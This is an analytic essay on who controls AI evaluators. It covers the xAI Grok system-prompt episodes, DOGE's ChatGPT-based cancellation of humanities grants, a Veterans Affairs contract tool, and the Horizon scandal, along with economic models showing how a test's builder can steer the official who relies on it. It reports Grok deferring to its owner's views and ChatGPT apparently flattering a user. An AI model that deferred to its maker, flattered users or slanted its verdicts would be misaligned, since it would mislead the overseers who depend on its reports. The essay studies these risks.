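Adan and colleagues applied the distinction to twelve projects that evaluated AI systems for African languages, users or institutions between 2022 and 2025. They judged how independent the African participants were, meaning whether they could choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval.

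| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared with them | Outsiders | 4 | None in one, minimal in another; two not assessed |
| African-led | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African-led | None needed, since the projects ran no models | 2 | Over their own analysis only |
| African-led | Partly African-held | 1 | Partial |
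| African-led | African-led | 2 | High |

The link is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run a test as part of independence. The more informative result is that no project with control over design but not infrastructure got beyond partial independence. The twelve cases, found through public documents, are also too few for statistical analysis.

Money explains less of the pattern than one might expect. SAfriSenti, one of the two highly independent projects, had no outside funding and used university hardware with some rented computing. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to another study, led from Barcelona. Its African co-authors were credited with collecting images, while other people designed the evaluation and analysed the results. Expensive hardware wasn't the obstacle to a larger role, since the study ran on a single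 consumer-grade graphics card.

The researchers then looked at three exercises in which up to ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes tested models together, between November 2024 and July 2025. In all three, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing in the third, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented record of running models in the exercises.

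In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India wasn't a member and Kenya hadn't set the scoring, so the people most likely to spot the judges' mistakes had little control over the judges. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of work caused the mistakes. They also can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or had agreed to specialise in other work.

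The same distinction applies to METR and the British institute. They design their own tests, but they depend on developers to supply unreleased models. An AI company that fears a bad result can withhold its model instead of interfering with the scorer.

### Grok and the missing review

Inside an AI company, the same people may control both an AI system's instructions and the machines that run it, so a single employee may be able to change how the system behaves. Three episodes in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network X. All three concerned Grok's behaviour as an assistant, not as an evaluator.

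In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change.

Early on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem ended within hours. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review, in which colleagues check a change before it takes effect, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

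xAI didn't name the employee. It also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI didn't explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access or why the change went unnoticed at first. Almost everything known about the culprits in both episodes comes from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming individuals.

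Afterwards xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the chatbot around the clock. These are sensible measures against unauthorised edits, but they are less useful when odd behaviour has another cause.

A case of that kind occurred in July. xAI launched Grok 4 days after an earlier version had praised Hitler, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, the independent researcher Willison (2025) describes paying for an account and asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. The Decoder's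 *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar behaviour on abortion and immigration, although xAI didn't tell Grok to follow Musk in its official instructions.

xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduced, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, it looked for what the company or Musk had said and tried to match that. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions, as part of its case for more research on secret loyalties. But if xAI's account is right, nobody put the habit there on purpose, and users could watch the searches happen, so it wasn't a secret loyalty.

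An LLM judge also follows a prompt, so someone with the same access could alter its verdicts just as fast. The alteration would probably last longer, because hardly anyone outside the ministry would see its evaluator's verdicts. Grok's remarks about South Africa were public and absurdly out of place, and they still continued for hours. The July episode raises the separate worry that an evaluator facing a question of judgement might defer to its maker's known views, leaving no suspicious edit for a reviewer to find.

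### How many people could do it unnoticed?

Staff size doesn't show how many people can alter an evaluator. METR's 25 technical staff can't all edit the same test, and some people who influence an evaluator aren't on staff, such as the roughly 40 contractors who ranked answers for OpenAI's 2022 reward model.

The closest thing to an estimate is one researcher's 2026 guess about whose interests a secretly loyal AI might serve. The researcher put the number of high-priority suspects at about 25, counting senior officials of hostile states, the United States and its allies, as well as the heads of AI companies. Adding technical insiders with access to training systems at the leading AI companies brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. The researcher gave no calculation for these figures. They include possible beneficiaries, such as foreign ministers, who may have no access to any of the systems,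 and insiders who may be unable to hide a change from colleagues. They exclude people who build tools on finished models, including the ministry's two contractors.

The rules for making changes can matter as much as the number of people who can make them. Suppose 20 people can edit an evaluator, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to corrupt it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If every change needs a second person's approval, at least two of them must be willing, and the chance falls to about 1.7%. With 100 people, the figures are 63% and 26%. A small staff is safer by this measure, though it has fewer people who might notice something wrong.

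The 1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because a chief executive can give orders to both the person who makes the change and the person who approves it. Requiring a second person's approval also helps only if nobody can bypass that requirement, as somebody did at xAI.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved learn details of an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy gives a dishonest employee less to leak, but it presumably also leaves fewer colleagues who could tell that a test of the model was slanted.

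A single person can alter a prompt, if xAI's account of May 2025 is accurate. There is no comparable public case of deliberate tampering with a reward model, so it is unknown how many people that would take. Such tampering could be hard to detect, since OpenAI needed several releases to trace its goblins to a reward even though the cause was accidental and nobody was hiding it. The known cases are also a biased sample because they exclude changes nobody noticed.

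A minister could better estimate how many people can alter her evaluator if each builder gave her a list of everyone who can change the model, the labels, the prompt, the weights or the pass mark, and a record of which changes were made without a second person's approval. The contractors could probably produce theirs in an afternoon. The company that trained the model might refuse, and if it did send a list, she couldn't easily tell whether it was complete.

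## What happened when officials let a few people's AI tool judge for them?

A minister can ask who is able to alter her AI evaluator only if she knows she has one. In the spring of 2025, Michael McDonald, acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), didn't know he had one. The NEH is the American agency that pays for history books, archives and museum exhibitions. In three weeks, two young officials from outside the agency went through its grants, partly with ChatGPT, and cancelled more than 1,400 of them in McDonald's name.

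The grantees sued, and the government had to hand over emails and spreadsheets and let officials testify under oath. As a result, Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the officials' use of ChatGPT in unusual detail. In the same month, a software engineer wrote a second tool for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The public record of that tool is less detailed, and most of it comes from journalists.

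### How the endowment normally judged grants

Congress created the endowment in 1965 with an advisory council of 26 private citizens and gave its chairman the final say on grants. He must have the council's recommendation before he approves or rejects an application, unless the grant is small or the council takes too long. By then, a peer-review panel and the agency's staff have already assessed the application. Adam Wolfson, who has also served as acting chairman, testified that chairmen follow the council more than 90% of the time because they trust the peer review.

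The chairman relied on other people's judgement before anyone brought in AI. But those people knew the subject and worked in separate groups, one after another, so it would have been hard for any two of them to decide a thousand grants. The agency also rarely cancelled grants. Wolfson could remember only a couple of cancellations in about two decades there, after grantees had broken the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. The endowment's staff reviewed the grants awarded since Joe Biden became president in 2021 and rated each one's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. McDonald testified that the staff did this to find grants the agency might cancel. The agency would presumably have canceled some of them based on the staff's ratings alone.

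### A one-line question

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to meet McDonald. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team that Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, awarded grants or assessed scholarship in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "equality", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted his finds into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The day after the meeting, the agency sent them the staff's ratings. Fox and Cavanaugh read the short project descriptions in the spreadsheet but never opened the applications.

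Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

The words "at all" set the pass mark about as low as it could go. Here are some of the grants for which ChatGPT answered yes:

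| Grant | ChatGPT's explanation, in short |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | The work celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | The edition adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
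| A history of how plastics companies got American cities to change their building codes | The companies influenced city officials |
| A new pavilion at a whaling museum | The museum wants visitors to have an inclusive experience |

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT guessed what Fox was looking for and supplied reasons to please him. This is plausible, because that same spring OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT's model for flattering users. But McMahon cites no test of the idea, and the question alone may explain the answers, since most people could find some link between Roman law and inclusion if asked whether there was any.

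ChatGPT's answers on two grants for similar projects about veterans show more of how it interpreted DEI. One grant would have paid for discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered yes on the ground that the project recognised their contributions. The other would have paid for veterans and serving military members to discuss writing about war, with separate sessions for residents of West Texas. ChatGPT answered no, on the ground that the project was about veterans. Fox's question didn't mention ethnicity, so the model seems to have added that criterion itself.

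ChatGPT answered yes for some grants that the staff, who knew the agency's work, had rated not applicable. Fox took each yes as a reason to cancel. A careful builder would have sent the disputed grants to someone who could read the applications.

### How the answers became cancellations

The final lists of grants combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. Fox marked each grant yes or no for DEI and pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale".

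About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation. McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE had marked as related to DEI, though she doesn't say how many were marked solely because of ChatGPT. DOGE cancelled the other roughly 420 because they dated from Biden's presidency. Only about 40 grants from those years survived, and most paid for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

A yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, as Cavanaugh confirmed under oath, and a no gave it little protection. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. DOGE ended 97% of the grants anyway, so ChatGPT's main contribution may have been to give DOGE a reason it could write beside each one. Still, McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled the 1,057 grants only for their supposed link to DEI.

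McDonald didn't know where the explanations came from when he received the lists. He later testified that he didn't think AI was a suitable tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 31 March Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

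The next day McDonald asked Fox to spare every grant whose rationale showed no connection with DEI. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations he was using to argue against its verdicts. If the spreadsheet had held only scores, he would have had much less basis for objecting. But in the same email he accepted that the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused his request.

Fox sent most of the cancellation notices on 2 April. They came from an email address outside the agency, and DOGE had typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. The agency's chief information officer, who had helped compile the staff's ratings, told one grantee that the staff hadn't realised it was happening.

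McDonald insisted that he had made the final decisions. But he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept a grant for new entries in an encyclopaedia of Virginia while cancelling others, and he agreed that several of ChatGPT's rationales made no sense. One had linked DEI to a project to digitise old medical books with flaps that readers could lift. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and had used McDonald's name to make them look like his.

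### Whose verdict was it?

The government argued in court that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". On 7 May 2026 she ruled for the grantees without a trial, because the important facts weren't in dispute. She held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

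The Authors Guild, a writers' association and one of the plaintiffs, says that the court ordered the government to withdraw every notice and restore the grants of about 1,400 recipients. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. The American Council of Learned Societies, another plaintiff, is also appealing, but it says in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* that its appeal concerns offices and programmes the endowment closed.

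If the ruling stands, an American agency that acts on an AI tool's classifications can't deny responsibility for them. This gives officials a good reason to learn how such a tool works, but doesn't make it easier to find out. The ruling doesn't cover OpenAI, which built the model, because nobody sued the company.

The public might never have learned about the question Fox put to ChatGPT. McMahon recounts that the government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or any other automated screening. It produced about 3,700 more after she ordered a fuller search. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had also used the messaging app Signal, which had automatically deleted some of their messages. The grantees had well-funded associations behind them and a judge who insisted on seeing the records, but someone whose benefit claim was denied by an agency would usually have neither.

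### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

On 17 March 2025, five days after the meeting at the endowment, Sahil Lavingia started work for DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. He was a software engineer with no experience of government or health care. On his second day he finished a tool, written partly with AI, that picked out contracts the department could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published its findings in June 2025.

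An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia's tool gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. He said it used an older model because the VA already had that one under contract. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then classified the contract as munchable or not.

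The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the 1,100 contracts would have cost over $37 billion together, a total that might have alerted anyone who checked it to the error. Experts told ProPublica that the correct values were available in public databases.

Lavingia had told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but he hadn't explained how a hospital works or which contracts the law requires. The model flagged internet connections for cancellation because they were several steps removed from patients. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, because it found no information about the contract and so nothing showing that it involved direct care. Lavingia may never have thought about what the model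 should do when information was missing.

He also told the model to flag contracts related to DEI and, like Fox, didn't define the term. At the endowment, Roman law and the Boston Pops counted as DEI, but at the VA the model flagged very few contracts on those grounds. Procurement experts pointed out that the opening pages of a contract would seldom mention DEI. An official who had read both prompts could hardly have predicted such different results.

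Revisions made the tool stricter. ProPublica found that the only clarifications added to the prompt in response to past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Each correction may have been reasonable on its own, but if people report only the contracts a tool misses, and not those it flags wrongly, it will flag more with every revision.

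VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the process, saying contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times before the department cancelled a contract. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He also said that no contract had ended without human review and that VA staff had corrected the wrong values.

The available numbers are consistent with the VA's account. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancellations to the tool's list of more than 2,000 contracts. But the VA hadn't given Congress enough detail to show how many of the other cancellations came from the list, and employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

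The value of the review depends on how much time and space the reviewers had to justify keeping a contract. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours and 255 characters. Nobody outside the department knows whether the reviewers of his list had more. If they did, the tool may have determined only which contracts somebody had to defend. That would still be considerable influence for two days' work, because staff would not have to defend contracts that nobody questioned.

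### Where the builders' power came from

In both agencies, a few people who didn't know the work wrote the instructions the AI used to judge it, and at the endowment nobody corrected its verdicts. It is less clear how much of these people's power came from the AI.

McDonald spotted some of the mistakes and objected to them in writing, but he still lost. Economists would say that DOGE had the real authority and he had only the formal right to decide. Better information about the grants wouldn't have helped him much, though, because he believed that Fox and Cavanaugh, who worked for the White House, could overrule him. They could probably have done the same with a list they had compiled by hand. Reading 1,200 short descriptions at three minutes each would take 60 hours, less than a working week for two people.

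The VA's 76,000 contracts were a bigger job, but at an hour each, about 430 people could have read them all in the 30 days. The department had nearly 500,000 employees. Few were contracting experts and most had patients to look after, but the VA could have assigned more people to the job than one engineer. A ruler with 30,000 AI agents would not have the option of assigning more people.

Both tools also judged human work, in fields where many people could recognise a mistake. Anyone who has heard a Boston Pops concert can tell that something went wrong with the verdict on it. If an evaluator had misjudged a long piece of code written by another AI, McDonald would probably have found nothing to object to.

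Lavingia published his code online, by his account with Elon Musk's approval. He had worked at DOGE for nearly two months when he lost his job after talking to *Fast Company* about his work. The VA declined to comment on his dismissal or say whether it would keep using the tool. Writing the tool's instructions had given him influence over thousands of contracts, but his employer could still dismiss him and keep the code. This is only one case, involving a simple tool whose code anyone could read, so it doesn't settle whether those who rely on AI tools can usually replace the people who build them.

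### Judgement moved to the designers before AI

Governments handed this kind of judgement to software designers long before ChatGPT. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Caseworkers once decided each case themselves, with some freedom to judge what was fair. Then computers guided them through set questions. Eventually the software decided routine cases by itself, and the remaining staff mostly dealt with queries and complaints.

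The people who turned the law into software now had to judge what it meant. A statute might say that a student living away from home gets a larger grant. A caseworker could wait until he met a student who went home every weekend to decide whether she qualified, whereas a programmer had to decide in advance for all such students. The change had advantages, since software treats like cases alike and doesn't favour a caseworker's friends. But few of the ways that citizens and parliaments held officials to account applied to the software's designers.

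At the endowment, too, judgement moved from many reviewers to the person who wrote the instructions. But the programmer of a student-grant system has to define "away from home" for the program to run, and a lawyer can then check the definition. Fox never had to define DEI, because ChatGPT would answer without a definition. The meaning therefore came from a model OpenAI had trained for other purposes.

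The endowment's evaluator therefore had two layers of builder, Fox and OpenAI, and neither had decided that Roman law counted as DEI. Fox left the meaning of DEI to the model, and OpenAI's staff had presumably never heard of his question. McMahon's ruling makes the government responsible for the result, but she could find no one who had made that choice. A principal who asked for the evaluator's definition of DEI would have found that there was no written one.

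### Horizon and the supplier's word

Fox and Cavanaugh had White House backing, but Britain's Post Office scandal shows how a supplier can gain power over verdicts without political support. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people on evidence from Horizon, including some prosecuted by other authorities.

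The Post Office treated figures from its accounting system, Horizon, as proof of whether subpostmasters were honest, though Horizon contained no AI and wasn't designed to judge people. Subpostmasters who suspected a fault couldn't inspect the system, and the Post Office itself relied on Fujitsu for technical records, explanations and witnesses. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence supporting Horizon's reliability in several prosecutions. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that Jenkins had known of bugs and hadn't told the courts. The people convicted didn't learn of this advice until 2020.

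In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Any branch's accounts could therefore have contained entries that the subpostmaster hadn't made and couldn't see.

Dependence on Fujitsu doesn't fully excuse the Post Office. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told the public inquiry in January 2024 that Horizon had bugs from the start and that everyone involved knew about them. He had an interest in spreading the blame, but the inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, reported in 2025 that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the early system could make errors. Admitting that would have cast doubt on years of prosecutions, so the Post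 Office also had its own reason to accept what Fujitsu said.

DOGE could drop Lavingia within two months, but the Post Office couldn't easily drop Fujitsu because thousands of branches needed Horizon every day. The branches were still using it in 2024, when Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions.

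## How far can the builder of a test steer the person who relies on it?

Much of Fujitsu's power over the Post Office came from knowing things about Horizon that the Post Office didn't. Economists have studied how much a person can use information alone to influence someone who is free to ignore him. Their models concern managers, prosecutors and inspectors, so they apply to the ministry's two contractors only where the same assumptions hold.

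### Deciding without the right to decide

The distinction between the formal right to decide and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In its model, a principal and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick at random. The principal's investigation succeeds with probability E, and the subordinate's with probability e. A successful investigation reveals what every project is worth.

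If the principal's investigation succeeds, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only his succeeds, he recommends his own favourite. She knows that it may not be hers, but she accepts it because the alternative is to do nothing or risk the disaster. The subordinate therefore decides in effect with probability:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the ministry's evaluator has something useful to report on 90% of drafts, so e is 0.9. When officials can read half the drafts, E is 0.5 and the evaluator's recommendation settles 45% of cases. If the agents then start writing 25 times as many drafts, the same officials can read only one in 50. E falls to 0.02 and the recommendation settles 88% of cases, even though the law hasn't changed and the minister can still overrule any recommendation.

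Holding e at 0.9 is a simplification. In the model, a subordinate investigates harder when the principal is less likely to overrule him, so e rises as E falls. If e had been only 0.7 when officials read half the drafts, the recommendation would have settled 35% of cases, and the change would have been larger.

The cost to the principal depends on how far the subordinate's favourites suit her. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and write it as α, the share of her best project's value that she can expect from his favourite. If her best project is worth 1, her expected benefit, before counting the cost of her time, is:

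E + (1 − E) × e × α

When α is 0.9, the fall in E from 0.5 to 0.02 lowers the minister's benefit from about 0.91 to 0.81, which she might happily accept in return for 25 times as many decisions. When α is 0.3, the same fall lowers her benefit from about 0.64 to 0.28. Losing real authority can therefore do her little harm or a great deal, and if she reads only one draft in 50, she will find it hard to tell which.

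In Aghion and Tirole's model, overloading the principal can be useful. The best organisation gives her more subordinates than would be profitable if their behaviour stayed the same, because they have more incentive to find good projects when she is too busy to interfere. She could also promise not to interfere, but her subordinates would not believe her.

This argument applies to finding good projects, but closer checking improves behaviour when everyone already knows what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement. Leaving a contractor alone might therefore get the minister better criteria for claimants who have lost their payslips, but it won't stop the contractor from quietly lowering a pass mark.

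A subordinate may also prefer his principal to stay ignorant. Suppose he knows something that would make her own investigation easier. In the model, he gains by telling her only if her favourite project would give him, on average, more than a fraction e of his best outcome. If e is 0.9, their interests must match almost perfectly. Contractors who understand an evaluator well may therefore have little reason to explain it clearly, even if they have nothing shameful to hide.

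The subordinate in the model knows the individual case, which fits the ministry badly. The contractor chose a rule before the claims arrived and has never seen most of the claims his evaluator judges. The 88% is therefore the share of decisions that the evaluator's output settles, and possibly nobody consciously chose any of them. To find out what the contractor can gain from choosing the rule, we need a model in which somebody designs a test.

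### How 30% guilty becomes 60% convicted

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who only wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

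The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor is legally required to report the full result honestly. She acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty if his investigation always reveals the truth.

He can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent. Let x be the probability that an innocent defendant gets the incriminating result. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a defendant with this result is guilty:

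P(guilty, given the incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The judge convicts if this is at least one half, which requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3. The prosecutor therefore sets x at 3/7, the highest value that still works. The share of defendants convicted is:

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Of every 100 defendants, the judge convicts 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and acquits the other 40. She knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. But whenever she sees an incriminating result, guilt is exactly as likely as innocence, so she has no reason to acquit. (The model assumes that she convicts when the chances are equal. Otherwise the prosecutor would make x very slightly smaller.)

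No evidence can change the judge's average belief, because good news about some defendants has to balance bad news about others. The prosecutor can only choose how to group the 30 guilty defendants with innocent ones. The judge will convict a group if at least half of it is guilty, so 30 guilty defendants are enough for 60 convictions.

The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. If she had acquitted everyone without it, she would have been right 70 times in 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, so she is still right 70 times.

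### The same test for AI work

Suppose only 30 of every 100 drafts the ministry's agents write on complicated claims are sound, and a contractor earns a fee for each draft the minister signs. He builds an evaluator that passes all 30 sound drafts and 30 of the 70 unsound ones, and he tells her these error rates truthfully. If she signs any draft that has at least a 50% chance of being sound, she signs all 60 that pass, and half of them are unsound.

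A minister who fears unsound decisions more would insist on better odds. If signing an unsound draft does four times as much harm as refusing a sound one, she should sign only when a draft is at least 80% likely to be sound. The same algebra then gives the most signatures that a contractor can get out of her:

share of drafts signed = share of drafts that are sound / chance of soundness she requires

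| Harm of signing an unsound draft, compared with refusing a sound one | Chance of soundness she requires | Drafts signed out of 100 | Unsound drafts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 4 times as great | 80% | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| 19 times as great | 95% | 31.6 | 1.6 |

Strictness greatly reduces the number of unsound decisions, so it limits how far the contractor can steer her, but it doesn't make the evaluator worth buying. In the middle row, the 7.5 unsound drafts do as much harm as refusing every draft, including the 30 sound ones, would have done. The same is true in the other rows, so the contractor keeps the whole benefit of the test.

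The evaluator's mistakes would also all be among the drafts it passed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under the best test for the persuader, the other person is certain she is right whenever she takes the action the persuader likes least. The evaluator's rejections would therefore all be correct. If officials reviewed only the rejected drafts, perhaps because the agents' supplier had complained about them, they would find no mistakes and conclude that the evaluator was excellent.

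A little more information about those drafts would help the minister. In the original example, even a small amount of further evidence after an incriminating result helps the judge, because that result alone leaves her undecided. If an official notices that a passed draft cites a repealed regulation, the draft's chance of being sound drops below half and the minister refuses it. A contractor who expected officials to check the drafts would build a more accurate evaluator.

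The contractor also benefits because the minister can only sign or refuse. Kamenica and Gentzkow give another example, in which a politician chooses a policy on a continuous scale and a lobbyist decides what study to fund. The lobbyist wants a mixture of the best policy for society and a fixed policy of his own. If he gives society's interest more than half the weight, he funds a study that reveals everything, and if he gives it less than half, he funds none. A slanted study is never his best choice. It makes no difference how extreme his fixed policy is, because no study can reduce the part of his disappointment that comes from it.

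This result depends on how the example measures gains and losses, and Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Still, the result suggests that a builder has more room to steer a minister when she turns an evaluator's scores into a single pass or fail than when she uses them to adjust, say, how much work a supplier gets.

### If the builder has no favourite, or the principal doesn't know the test

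The contractor in this example wants signatures, but many builders don't care how a case turns out. OpenAI's staff presumably had no wish to see the edition of Roman laws lose its grant. A builder with no preferred outcome has no reason to blur a test, but can still make ordinary errors, and those have no particular limit. A scheming contractor has to keep at least 50% of the passed drafts sound, or a minister who knows the error rates will stop signing. A careless contractor could easily let that figure fall to 40% without noticing, and the minister will go on signing if she doesn't know it either.

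A builder who mostly shares the principal's aims won't necessarily tell her more. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader does at least as well when the other person's preferences move closer to his, but he may then tell her less because it takes less to sway her. A loyal contractor who is sure the minister would agree with him might show her very little.

The assumption that the principal knows how the test works matters more for evaluators. Kamenica's (2019) later review of this research covers only decision makers who understand how their information is produced, and the minister often won't. If she believes that the evaluator passes only sound drafts, the contractor can build it to pass all 100 and she will sign them all. The limit of 60 therefore applies to a contractor who steers her openly, but one who misleads her can exceed it until she finds out.

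She could catch the contractor without reading his prompt if she knew what share of the drafts were sound. If only 30 in 100 are sound, an evaluator that passes more than 60 must be passing mostly unsound ones. To estimate that share, she would need officials to judge a new random sample of drafts carefully from time to time. If the sample were old, the contractor could say, perhaps correctly, that the agents had improved since then.

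Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the persuader can't distort or hide a result once he has it. They cite cases where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol patients if they want a major journal to consider it. They also prove that a persuader who can't commit to reporting results truthfully never gains more than one who can. That proof, too, concerns a listener who understands what the persuader can do.

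A contractor could commit himself quite firmly to the test he describes, because a computer program applies its instructions regardless of which verdict he would prefer. He could do this by giving the ministry a dated copy of the prompt, the criteria and the pass mark before the drafts arrive. Without that copy, he could adjust the pass mark after seeing the results, and the minister would be looking at a different test from the one he had described to her.

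An economist connected this theory with AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the 2011 paper. The economist was concerned about persuasive AI, so the AI system takes the prosecutor's place, and nobody builds a test for someone else to use. The discussion also includes the objection that in most cases it is practically impossible to list every possible state of the world. This is less of a problem for an evaluator with a narrow job, because whether a draft follows benefit law is often close to a yes-or-no question, although the contractor and the minister may not mean quite the same thing by "sound".

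### Who could buy the builder?

The minister could remove the contractor's reason to want signatures by paying him a flat fee, but somebody else could then give him a new one. Tirole (1985) argues in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that when people inside an organisation form coalitions against the person at the top, this can considerably reduce both the effort that goes into supervision and the communication within the hierarchy.

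His model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent (here a worker, not an AI system). The agent knows how easy his job is and wants the principal to think it is harder, so that he can do less for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. He can't forge this proof, but he can hide it, and the agent can secretly pay him to do so.

The agent will pay up to the amount he would lose if the principal saw the proof. To get honest reports, the principal therefore has to reward the supervisor by at least as much as his silence is worth:

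reward for reporting ≥ what the agent would lose × share of a bribe that the supervisor could actually enjoy

Suppose the company that supplies the ministry's agents would lose £1 million if a contractor reported that the agents skip a check required by law. The company would then pay up to £1 million to keep him quiet. If keeping the bribe secret would waste 40% of it, he could receive up to £600,000, so the ministry's reward for reporting must be at least that much. The ministry pays only when he reports something, so if the chance of such a discovery is 5% a year, the expected annual cost is £30,000. That is fairly cheap, but few ministries would write the reward into a contract. Without it, someone on a fixed salary of £50,000 might have to turn down a bribe worth 12 years' pay to report the problem.

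A heavier penalty for the supplier makes this harder. If the supplier stood to lose £2 million, the contractor's silence would be worth twice as much and the reward would have to double. The minister might do better to give each supplier less work, so that less depended on any single report.

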